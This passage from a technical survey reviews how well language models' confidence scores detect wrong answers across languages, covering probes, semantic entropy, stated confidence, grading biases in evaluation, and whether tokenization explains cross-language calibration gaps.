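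This comparison makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. On the questions about capitals, semantic entropy's advantage over guessing fell by more than half from English to Urdu. On the science questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, the advantage over guessing fell by about half from English to Bengali for the model's accuracy, semantic entropy and the classifier. The conclusion holds best for the questions about official languages, where neither detector's performance fell much in any language.

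The classifier beat both sampling methods on average in every language and task. But it had been trained on graded answers to the same kind of question in the same language (about 2,000 for capitals), which gave it an advantage. SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy on capitals but worse on the multiple-choice questions.

Grading errors probably widened the gaps between languages. For capitals, countries and official languages, an answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. This method agreed with human judgment about 95% of the time in English and 88% in the other languages, where most disagreements were over correct answers spelled differently from the reference. Marking these answers wrong lowers measured accuracy and probably AUROC too, because the model may have been rightly confident in them.

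Datta and colleagues also measured the entropy of each model's first answer token. On capitals, Mistral 24B's average entropy rose from 0.33 in English to 1.52 in Hindi as its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 32%, but its entropy rose only from 0.45 to 0.46. A threshold on first-token entropy would send many more of Mistral's answers for human review in Hindi than in English, but perhaps not many more of Llama's.

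### Classifiers trained in one language and used in another

Datta and colleagues found that a classifier trained on graded answers in English, where they are easiest to collect, mostly didn't work in other languages. On questions about capital cities, its AUROC was 0.62 in German, 0.54 in Hindi, 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu. Classifiers of the same type trained separately on each language reached 0.70 to 0.74, and one trained on all five languages together did almost as well.

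They explain the failure with a simplified example. Suppose the internal state is a single number. In English, it is around 5 for right answers and -5 for wrong ones. In Urdu, it is around -10 for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate in either language, but the rule that works in English, which treats positive numbers as right answers, misjudges nearly every Urdu answer.

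In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) had more success with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Their probe takes a learned weighted average of the hidden states of all layers and converts this into a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it only on French and tested it on English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

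| Score | Spanish AUROC | Spanish calibration error | Russian AUROC | Russian calibration error | Japanese AUROC | Japanese calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-trained probe | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

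The length-normalized likelihood ranked answers about as well as the probe in Spanish and Russian and much better in Japanese. But its scores were far too high for a model that got only 12% to 18% of these questions right, and the probe was much better calibrated. P(True) also had low calibration errors, but they mean little here, because scoring every answer zero would have given errors of 0.12 to 0.18.

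A probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the same test, so the hidden states contained information that the French probe did not detect. English was also difficult, with an AUROC of 0.70. The ranking generally transferred better between similar languages, while calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both languages.

The choice of layer may explain why this probe transferred better than the classifiers in Datta and colleagues' study, which used only the final layer. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed middle layers from the probe, it did worse, and removing later layers sometimes improved it. Earlier research had found that middle layers represent different languages in similar ways, while the last layers are more specific to one language. But Kyriakou and colleagues tested mostly European languages with plenty of training data, so it isn't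 clear whether their probe would work in Urdu or Bengali.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) presents a larger detector that follows how the hidden states change from layer to layer. With Mistral 7B on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, its AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bengali and 0.785 in Amharic. The best competing method's AUROC fell from 0.954 in English to 0.623 in Amharic.

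A real monitor may score lower than this, because the model was reading answers it hadn't written. In the paper's other test, on trivia questions, the right answers were reference answers and a small model, Gemma 2 2B, wrote the wrong ones. A detector could partly separate them by style or length, but a real monitor has to separate right and wrong answers written by the same model. It is also unclear from the paper whether each language had its own detector, so the results are weak evidence that a detector trained in one language works in another.

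### Confidence from intermediate layers

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied calibration in eight families of models and over 100 languages. On translated multiple-choice questions, Llama 3's expected calibration error was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in 14 other languages. Each answer was a single token, so the number of tokens in the answer can't explain the gap. Training data probably plays a part, since Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had errors of 0.121 in English and 0.137 in other languages.

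A language model normally converts only its final layer's hidden state into token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to every layer and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. The final layer was the best calibrated in English, but slightly earlier layers were better in most other languages, starting from about the 24th of 32 layers in Llama 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training focused on English adapts the last layers to English and makes them less suited to other languages.

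Their method, Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble (LACE), uses a small graded sample in each language to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final one, then averages the probabilities from those layers. They also combined it with isotonic regression, which learns a rising curve that converts scores into observed accuracy. These are the results on the multiple-choice questions for Llama 3 and Aya, a model designed for many languages:

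| Method | Llama 3 calibration error | Llama 3 AUROC | Aya calibration error | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 0.143 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.67 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 0.031 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

LACE also improved the ranking of answers for Llama 3, but for Aya it improved only the calibration. Isotonic regression on Aya's final layer alone, with one curve for all languages, lowered the error to 0.092. LACE used a separate curve for each language, which may explain part of its advantage in the last row.

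The gains were less consistent when Llama 3 had to write out its answers. On MKQA, LACE lowered the average calibration error in languages other than English from 0.257 to 0.211 but raised it in English from 0.155 to 0.182. On mathematics problems, it lowered the error in the other languages from 0.384 to 0.193 but slightly raised it in English. An operator could keep using the final layer for English and use LACE for the other languages.

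A score from an intermediate layer can have a low calibration error without being useful. On the mathematics problems in Bengali, one score had an error of 0.66 at the final layer and 0.016 at layer 23. But the model solved only 18% of those problems, so a constant score of 0.18 would have had no calibration error, even though it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues picked layer 23 using the same problems, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

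### Confidence stated by the model

A model can also write down how confident it is, usually as a percentage. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MLINGCONF*, compared stated confidence with P(True) and the geometric mean in five languages. They used trivia, arithmetic, common-sense and science questions, which GPT-4 had translated from English. The table gives averages over the four sets:

| | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
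|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, stated confidence: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5, stated confidence: calibration error | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometric mean: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometric mean: calibration error | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Both scores ranked answers about as well in Thai as in English, with similar AUROCs, but their calibration errors were about twice as large in Thai. A single threshold would therefore give different error rates in different languages with either score. Dividing by the token count can't have caused the larger error for stated confidence, because that score doesn't use the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

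Stated confidence had a higher average AUROC than the geometric mean for GPT-3.5 (0.70 compared with 0.65) but a lower one for Llama 3.1 (0.63 compared with 0.74). Xue and colleagues suggest that stated confidence works better in models that follow instructions well. Both models are several generations old, so an operator should repeat the comparison on the model in use.

Xue and colleagues also wrote questions about the culture, history and geography of places where each language is spoken. Models were most accurate, and their confidence most reliable, when the question was in the local language. Translating every question into English to get a better-calibrated score could therefore make the answers to these local questions worse.

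### Access and cost

| Method | Access needed | Extra computation per answer | Use of graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from probabilities | Token probabilities | 10 to 20 more answers, plus grouping | Setting the threshold |
| Semantic entropy from counts, or self-consistency | Text only | 10 to 20 more answers, plus grouping | Setting the threshold |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more tokens or a short request | Setting the threshold |
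| P(True) | Probability of one token | A short request | Setting the threshold |
| Classifier on internal states | Hidden states | Almost none | Training, preferably in every language |
| LACE | Hidden states of every layer | Very little | Choosing layers in each language |

Sampling takes more computation in languages with high token counts. Twenty extra samples of a 10-token English answer add 200 tokens, but they would add 600 in a language that needs three times as many tokens for the same content. Grouping the answers takes little computation by comparison. Kuhn and colleagues note that their grouping model compares two answers in less time than the main model takes to generate a single token.

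If the model is open and the operator can grade answers in every language, a classifier on internal states is usually the better choice. It adds almost no computation to each answer and did best in Datta and colleagues' tests. If the provider returns only text, the operator can use stated confidence or count samples. Before relying on counts in a new language, the operator should ask a fluent speaker to check about 100 of the grouping model's decisions. If 90 are right, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a grouping model that is close to guessing.

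## Testing a confidence score without rewarding length or language

An operator choosing between token probabilities, semantic entropy and a trained classifier has to test them on answers graded as right or wrong. Software usually does the grading, and it makes mistakes. If something such as the length or language of an answer affects both these mistakes and the confidence score, the test can favour a biased score.

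### When the score and the grader share a bias

One common grading method, ROUGE-L, counts the words that the answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Precision divides this count by the number of words in the answer, recall divides it by the number in the reference, and F1 combines the two. Many studies count an answer as right if F1 is above a threshold such as 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris":

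| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Grade at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Right |
| It is Paris | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Right |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.29 | Wrong |
| Paris or Lyon | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Right |

The full sentence is correct, but F1 marks it wrong because of its extra words, which also lower its sequence probability. The test would therefore count the low probability as a detected error, even though there is no error.

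Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how grading errors affect AUROC. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, they only pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $r$ the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $w$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to:

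$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(r + w - 1)$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.8$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both results are too low, but the better confidence score still has the higher AUROC.

Grading errors can change how confidence scores rank against each other if the errors and the scores both depend on something like answer length. Suppose a test has 100 short and 100 long answers, half of each are right, and a confidence score depends only on length, with short answers scoring higher. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 20 right answers as wrong, 10 short and 10 long, the AUROC stays at 0.5. If all 20 are long, it rises to 0.60, and if all 20 are short, it falls to 0.40. Grading more answers doesn't remove this bias, because the errors keep shifting the AUROC in the same direction.

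### Eight scores and seven ways of grading

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores, including sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and trained classifiers, on four sets of English questions with four models of about 7 billion parameters. They graded the answers with seven methods, which measured word overlap, compared embeddings or used another language model as a judge. Changing only the grading method changed which scores ranked best.

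Santilli and colleagues also ranked answers by length alone. Length was competitive with the real scores when the grader used word overlap or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. The relative ranking of sequence probability, perplexity and the classifiers also depended on the grader. They suggest that length bias may explain why sequence probability had ranked so well in an earlier benchmark.

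One study had people check 450 answers, with four ratings for each, to find out which automatic graders to trust. Language models used as judges agreed best with the raters. ROUGE-L recall came next, provided an answer counted as right only when its recall was 1. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, but it also gives "Paris or Lyon" full marks when the correct answer is "Paris", so a model could do well by listing several guesses.

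Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, with several caveats. The result may depend on the judge and its prompt, and people should check the judge's grades before using it on a new task. Judges also take more computation than counting words. If the same model grades the answers and helps compute the confidence score, its mistakes may affect both and make the score look better than it is. A model's stated confidence could share a subtler bias with the judge, such as a preference for a certain writing style.

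Rare words are another possible shared cause, besides length. Santilli and colleagues point out that they can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference answer. Rare words also usually take more tokens, so a test graded by word overlap may favor a score that tracks token count, even among answers with the same number of words.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that grading had a similar effect. For Mistral 7B's answers to real Google search queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 under ROUGE-L and 0.58 under a model judge. Semantic entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.73, so it was slightly worse than perplexity under ROUGE-L but better under the judge. In another experiment, repeating the sentences of an answer up to four times raised the AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.85 to 0.96.

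But length remained a useful predictor in that study even under the model judge. When the prompt included five example answers, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 for Mistral 7B. Perplexity reached 0.78 for Llama but only 0.64 for Mistral, worse than length. Santilli and colleagues may have found a different result because they asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less variation in length. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as wrong, and a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer. A model judge reduces the false advantage of length, but the test still has to show how well length does by itself.

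### Pooling languages

Language can distort a test in the same way as length, even if every grade is correct. The following numbers are an illustration, not data. In language A, a model gives 90 right and 10 wrong answers, and the score assigns each of them an uncertainty of 1. In language B, it gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, all with an uncertainty of 2. Within each language the score can't separate right from wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the languages gives 140 right and 60 wrong answers, which form 8,400 pairs:

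| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Which looks more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 | Tie |
| A | B | 4,500 | Right answer |
| B | A | 500 | Wrong answer |
| B | B | 2,500 | Tie |

Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74. A score that only detects the language looks useful.

Ranking the answers by language alone would also give 0.74, because answers in language B are wrong more often. The operator already knows the language of each answer, and a confidence score is useful only if it adds to what the operator already knows.

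Pooling can also make a score look worse than it is. If the uncertainties in the example were 2 in language A and 1 in language B, the pooled AUROC would be 0.26. This could happen with NLL per token, which can be lowest in the languages where the model performs worst, as with GPT-2 in Russian.

Grading errors can create the same pattern even when the model is equally good in both languages. Suppose it is right 90% of the time in each, but the grader marks 40 of the 90 right answers in language B as wrong. The grades then match those in the example, and the pooled AUROC of the language label rises from 0.50 to 0.74. If answers in language B take more tokens, any score that rises with the token count also gets a higher AUROC.

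### Right answers that a string match marks wrong

Errors of this size do occur. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a test of 250 grade-school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. The standard grading program looks for a number in the model's answer. It removes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, so it reads the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. It also fails to convert Bengali numerals. Correcting only this program had a large effect on measured accuracy:

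| Model and language | Original program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Swahili | 86.4% | 86.4% |

In Bengali, the correction recovered 103 of Gemma's 250 answers. A confidence score tested with the original grading program would have appeared badly overconfident. The grading errors could also share a cause with the score, because the original program was more likely to mark Bengali numerals wrong. These numerals use more bytes than the digits 0–9, so they may also take more tokens.

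Some of the remaining errors came from the questions. For example, one German translation asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not, so a correct answer to the German question didn't match the answer key. After Peter and colleagues also corrected the questions, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English.

Spelling causes similar problems in ordinary text. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) replaced correct answers in a reading test with valid spelling variants. The average F1 fell by 45.7 percentage points, but with only six pairs of spellings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 23.0 to 72.2. Dates written in different formats still got full marks under F1, even where they failed an exact match. Datta and colleagues' grader had the same weakness with place names.

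Some differences in word form and spelling are easy to correct before grading. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge in many cultures, reduced words to their stems in heavily inflected languages such as Arabic and removed accents in Spanish, French and Greek. However, removing accents makes the Spanish "papá" (dad) identical to "papa" (potato). The organizers avoided grading by similarity of meaning because it could accept wrong answers. For example, having a croissant for breakfast is similar to having bread, but it may be the wrong answer to a question about local habits.

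### Model judges outside English

A model judge can recognize an unusual spelling, but Santilli and colleagues checked their judges only in English. Evidence from other languages is less encouraging.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five language models grade parallel answers in a total of 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa was only about 0.3, and agreement with the English grades was weakest in languages with little training data.

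That figure makes the judges look worse than they were. Every answer in the experiment was a correct reference answer, and kappa can be low when nearly all the grades should be the same. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of answers in each of two languages, independently, its grades in the two languages agree 90.5% of the time, but kappa is 0. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.14. The acceptance rates are easier to interpret. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers to questions about a text and 85% of the mathematics answers. Because the experiment included no wrong answers, it can't measure how often a judge accepts one.

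*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did include wrong answers. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, had to pick the correct one of two answers to exam questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. The gap between languages was smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering.

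Zhou, Luo and colleagues also compared answers in different languages and found that judges tended to prefer the one with lower perplexity, with correlations of about -0.3 to -0.4. Perplexity explained only part of the judges' preference for certain languages. Any confidence score based on token probabilities may share the bias toward low perplexity. If the judge accepts a wrong answer because its wording is familiar, and the model under test is confident for the same reason, the test counts the error as a success.

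The bias can also go the other way. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight judges rate the same content in 23 languages. The judges gave higher ratings in languages with less training data, with Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom. Ratings from prompted judges varied by up to half a point on a five-point scale. For the four judges that produce a numerical reward, a language's average rating correlated at 0.81 with the summed NLL that the judge's underlying model assigned to the text.

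In a test that pools languages, a judge like this would accept more wrong answers in the languages where the summed NLL is highest, so the summed NLL would look worse than it is. The NLL per token was almost the same in all 23 languages, so the judge would distort that score's result less, making the comparison between the two scores unfair. Within a single language, the link between NLL and rating was inconsistent and sometimes negative, so testing each language separately removes much of the problem, but not necessarily all of it. The study measured ratings of quality and safety, but a judge that compares an answer with a reference may be less lenient.

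These studies disagree on whether judges are too strict or too lenient in languages with little training data, so an operator has to measure it, which researchers often don't do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only in English. One paper built a judge for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Newer judges are probably more accurate than the ones in these studies, but that needs checking in each language too.

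### A test protocol

1. Prepare the answer key in each language. Ask a fluent speaker to list accepted spellings, transliterations, date formats and number formats, and check that the grader accepts them.
2. Grade the answers with a model other than the one under test. Give it the reference answer and ask for a short explanation, which made GPT-4o's ratings more consistent between languages in Fu and Liu's experiments.
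3. In each language, have a fluent speaker check 100 answers that the grader marked right and 100 that it marked wrong. The checker needs to judge only whether the answer means the same as the reference, as Santilli and colleagues' raters did, and doesn't need to know the subject.
4. Compare the grader's error rates for confident and unconfident answers, and for short and long ones.
5. Report AUROC separately for each language, next to the AUROC of the token count alone.
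6. If a pooled figure is necessary, report the AUROC of the language label next to it.

The third step provides $r$ and $w$ for the formula above. They matter even if the grading errors are random, because different error rates can create a false gap between languages. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.80 in both English and Bengali. If $r$ and $w$ are both 0.95 in English, the measured value is 0.77. If $w$ is only 0.65 in Bengali, because the grader rejects many valid spellings, the measured value is 0.68. Solving the formula for $A$ recovers 0.80 for both languages.

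The fourth step is needed because this correction is valid only if the grader's errors are unrelated to the score. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of confident answers and 25% of unconfident ones, its errors make the score look better than it is, and the operator should improve the grader or use human grades. Small samples reveal only large differences between the grader's error rates. With 50 answers in each group and error rates near 10%, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

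An AUROC far below 0.5 for the token count is as informative as one far above it, since it means longer answers are right more often. If the token count does nearly as well as the confidence score, the operator can calculate the score's AUROC within bands of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector of unsupported statements. The detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four bands, so length can't explain most of its success. Among the longest tenth of the texts it was 0.865, but with only 31 texts the margin of error was 0.08. The same check works for scores adjusted for length by regression.

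A pooled AUROC can also leave out the misleading comparisons by counting only pairs from the same language. In the example with languages A and B, this leaves 3,400 pairs, all ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A reliable AUROC for a single language requires enough wrong answers as well as right ones. With 100 of each, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. With the same total split into 180 right and 20 wrong, the margin is about 0.1. A difference of 0.05 between two languages could therefore be due to chance in a test of this size. A larger difference may still arise because one language's questions are harder, unless the operator matches the languages on difficulty.

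## Finding out whether tokenization causes a confidence gap between languages

A careful test may still find that a confidence score works worse in Yoruba than in English. Higher token counts may be the cause, but languages that take more tokens usually also have less training text, and models answer less accurately in them. Too little training data could make a model's confidence unreliable however the tokenizer splits the text. The cause matters because correcting a score for length can't make up for a lack of training data.

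### Why correlations don't settle the question

In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) compared seven models' results on exam questions in 11 languages with statistics about their tokenizers. The best predictor of scores was the share of words that a tokenizer keeps whole. When this share was one standard deviation higher, scores were 5.7 points higher on average. But for Qwen2.5's tokenizer, the share correlated at 0.77 with the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough stand-in for the amount of training data. Adjusting for the number of articles reduced the difference to 4.3 points.

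Whether fertility was linked to the scores depended on which stand-in for training data Chiu adjusted for. The evidence for a link was weak before either adjustment (p = 0.065) and weaker after adjusting for Wikipedia (p = 0.14), but the link became highly significant after adjusting instead for the share of each vocabulary that belongs to the language's script (p = 0.0005). The real amounts of training data in each language would be better than either stand-in, but developers rarely publish them.

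Chiu also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share the same tokenizer and mix of training data. A tenfold increase in parameters added 34.9 points in English, where the tokenizer keeps 64% of words whole, and 25.8 points in Hindi, where it keeps 4% whole. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of splitting words, because English and Hindi differ in token counts and training data at every model size.

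### The same questions in two scripts

Some languages have two scripts, so a test can keep the language and the questions fixed and change only the writing. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, gave 11 models exam questions in 14 combinations of language and script, 12 of them Turkic. Four of the languages had identical questions in two scripts:

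| Language | More accurate script | Models that did better in it | Average difference in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 9 of 11 | 7.6 points | 0.038 |
| Uzbek | Latin | 8 of 11 | 2.7 points | 0.070 |
| Crimean Tatar | Latin | 7 of 11 | 2.5 points | 0.064 |
| Uyghur | No clear difference between Arabic and Latin | | 0.3 points | 0.898 |

Only the Kazakh difference is significant, and it could be due to chance. With four independent comparisons, there is a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if script makes no difference. But formatting problems probably made the Kazakh gap look smaller than it is. The study counted unreadable answers as wrong, and more than 60% of Gemma 2's answers in Cyrillic Kazakh were unreadable. Without that model, the average difference rises to 9.7 points.

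Comparing the same content in two scripts of one language doesn't control for how much training the model had on each script, so even a real difference wouldn't show that splitting caused it. Kazakh speakers mostly write in Cyrillic, so the models were probably trained on more Kazakh in that script. Cyrillic Kazakh also shares tokens with Russian, which Galyukshev and Alimova think explains the result. Similarly, they found that among five Turkic languages in Latin script, all 11 models were generally more accurate in those that shared more tokens with Turkish.

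Across all 14 combinations, fertility alone explained only 9% of the variance in accuracy when the researchers predicted results for a language they had left out of the fit. Each model's average accuracy in the other languages explained 44%. The tokenizer could still affect accuracy, because another tokenizer statistic, the variation in token length divided by fertility, explained 73% when combined with the model's accuracy in English and Russian. But that statistic may predict accuracy only because languages with plenty of text tend to get more of the vocabulary as well as more training.

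Galyukshev and Alimova compared accuracy, but not confidence, between scripts. For a monitor, the most informative case would be one where accuracy is the same in both scripts but the confidence score differs.

### Training models that differ only in their tokenizer

Researchers with enough computing power can keep the training data fixed and change the tokenizer. Lesci and colleagues isolated the effect of splitting one string, but two newer studies changed the whole tokenizer. The newer studies measured how well a model predicts text, using bits per byte, which suits comparisons within one language but not between languages.

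*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizers. In the 31 languages in the training data, tokenizers with higher fertility generally went with worse predictions. Across all 215 test languages, most of which weren't in the training data, higher fertility instead went with better predictions, with a correlation of -0.57 between fertility and bits per byte.

Meister attributes the reversal to how the vocabulary splits text in a language the model hasn't learned. A vocabulary built for other languages splits the text into bytes or short fragments, and the model spreads its probability over many of them. Its predictions are uncertain but calibrated. A broader vocabulary produces longer and rarer tokens, which the model processes as it would in the languages it learned them from, so it is often confident and wrong.

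Suppose there are ten possible continuations, each right a tenth of the time. If the model gives each a probability of 0.1, it is calibrated, with an average NLL of 2.3 nats. If it gives 0.9 to one familiar continuation and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine, it is overconfident, and the average NLL rises to 4.1 nats. Heavy splitting therefore doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence, and longer tokens can make overconfidence worse. Meister inferred this from bits per byte and didn't measure calibration directly.

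Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, extended this work to 123 models and 54 tokenizers. Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte. Much of that variance may come from measuring per byte, since the same sentence averages 124 bytes in Chinese and 356 in Bengali. The tokenizer still mattered within each of the 31 languages, where changing it changed the result by more than retraining the same model with a different random seed did.

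Languages with less training data were generally more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, with a correlation of -0.52 between a language's share of the data and the spread of its results. But many of these languages also use non-Latin scripts, and 31 languages were too few to separate the two factors.

They also left some languages out of the text used to build the tokenizer but kept them in the model's training text. Predictions got worse in every language left out, most of all in Chinese, by 0.264 bits per byte, followed by Korean, by 0.088. At those rates, a two-character answer (six bytes) would become three times less likely in Chinese and 1.4 times less likely in Korean. Confident answers may lose less probability, as with the penalty that Lesci and colleagues measured.

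Part of the penalty is indirect. Each model was trained on a fixed number of tokens, so when the tokenizer split a language more finely, the model was trained on less text in that language, with a median reduction of 18%. Tokenization can therefore widen a gap by limiting what the model learns, and adjusting the confidence score afterwards can't undo that.

Meister and colleagues gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text to the languages with the least model-training data, which should give those languages more tokens of their own. Predictions in those languages mostly got worse. Tamil received the largest share, and its bits per byte rose the most, by 0.267. When there was enough training text that the model never repeated a document, the increase in Tamil was about half as large, at 0.14. The researchers suspect that the model saw the extra tokens too rarely to learn them.

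The effect of a tokenizer thus depends on how much text the model has for learning its tokens, so a gap may not divide into fixed shares caused by tokenization and by training data. A lower token count in a new model also doesn't guarantee better probabilities. Both studies used small models, and neither measured confidence in answers.

### Answers of a single letter

When every answer to a multiple-choice question is one option letter, answer length can't differ between languages. Zhou and colleagues used such questions to study calibration, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used them to compare English with 16 African languages. The main test in Grimbly's study was AfriMMLU, a set of 500 exam questions professionally translated from English. Each model answered every question four times, with the options in different positions, and its confidence was the probability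 of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters.

Across seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, and accuracy was 69% in English and 35% in the African languages. Calibration error was 0.19 higher in the African languages. The number of tokens in the answer can't explain any of these differences. But the questions took more tokens in the African languages, so the way the tokenizer splits the input could still be a cause.

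Models that share a tokenizer can have different gaps. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.90 in English and from 0.58 to 0.63 in the African languages, so the gap widened slightly. Token counts were the same for both models, so something else must have contributed to the change.

### Matching accuracy or difficulty

Lower accuracy doesn't reduce AUROC by itself. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy matched African accuracy, the gap hardly changed. But models also have more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, and a question may be harder for a model in Yoruba than in English. Grimbly rated the difficulty of each English question by how many of 5,226 other models had got it wrong, then compared AUROC in several ways:

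| Comparison | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | -0.216 | -0.233 to -0.198 |
| All African questions, hardest English questions | 0.015 | -0.039 to 0.056 |
| The same hard questions in both | -0.046 | -0.101 to -0.001 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | -0.191 | -0.209 to -0.172 |

For the second row, Grimbly started with the hardest English questions and added easier ones until accuracy matched that of the African languages. The gap nearly disappeared because the models' confidence is also poor on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, lower than the average for the African languages over all questions.

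For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by how difficult they were in English, compared the languages within each group and averaged the results. Most of the gap remained. Other ways of rating difficulty and weighting the groups left between 54% and 91% of it.

Matching questions by English difficulty and matching them by accuracy give different results because a question that is easy in English may be hard in another language. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Yoruba. Matching by English difficulty compares the Yoruba version with the English version of the same question, despite the difference in accuracy. If we match by accuracy instead, we compare the Yoruba version with a different English question that the model also gets right 40% of the time.

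Matching questions by their difficulty in English therefore didn't make accuracy equal across languages. In the four easiest groups, accuracy was 46 to 56 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English. The AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest (correlation 0.86) and close to zero where accuracy was equal. But accuracy was equal only where it was close to chance in both English and the African languages, which leaves little confidence to compare. Grimbly concludes that we can't tell from the data whether the confidence score is worse in the African languages or the questions are harder there, and recommends reporting the raw gap alongside an adjusted one.

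A second benchmark, AfriXNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The raw gap was about as large, with an AUROC of 0.58 in the African languages and 0.78 in English. Matching accuracy reversed the gap in favor of the African languages. An operator who reported only the accuracy-matched figure could hide a real problem for users.

### Translating the questions and asking for stated confidence

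Grimbly also translated the African questions back into English with a small translation model. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and AUROC by 0.06. For questions of equal difficulty in English, the gap shrank by about a quarter, from -0.18 to -0.14.

The questions were originally in English, so a perfect translation back would restore them exactly and remove the whole gap. The remaining gap must come from errors by the translation model, the original translators or both, so the result doesn't show that the language of the question causes only a quarter of the gap. The experiment also can't separate the effect of splitting from that of knowledge of the language, because translating a question into English changes both.

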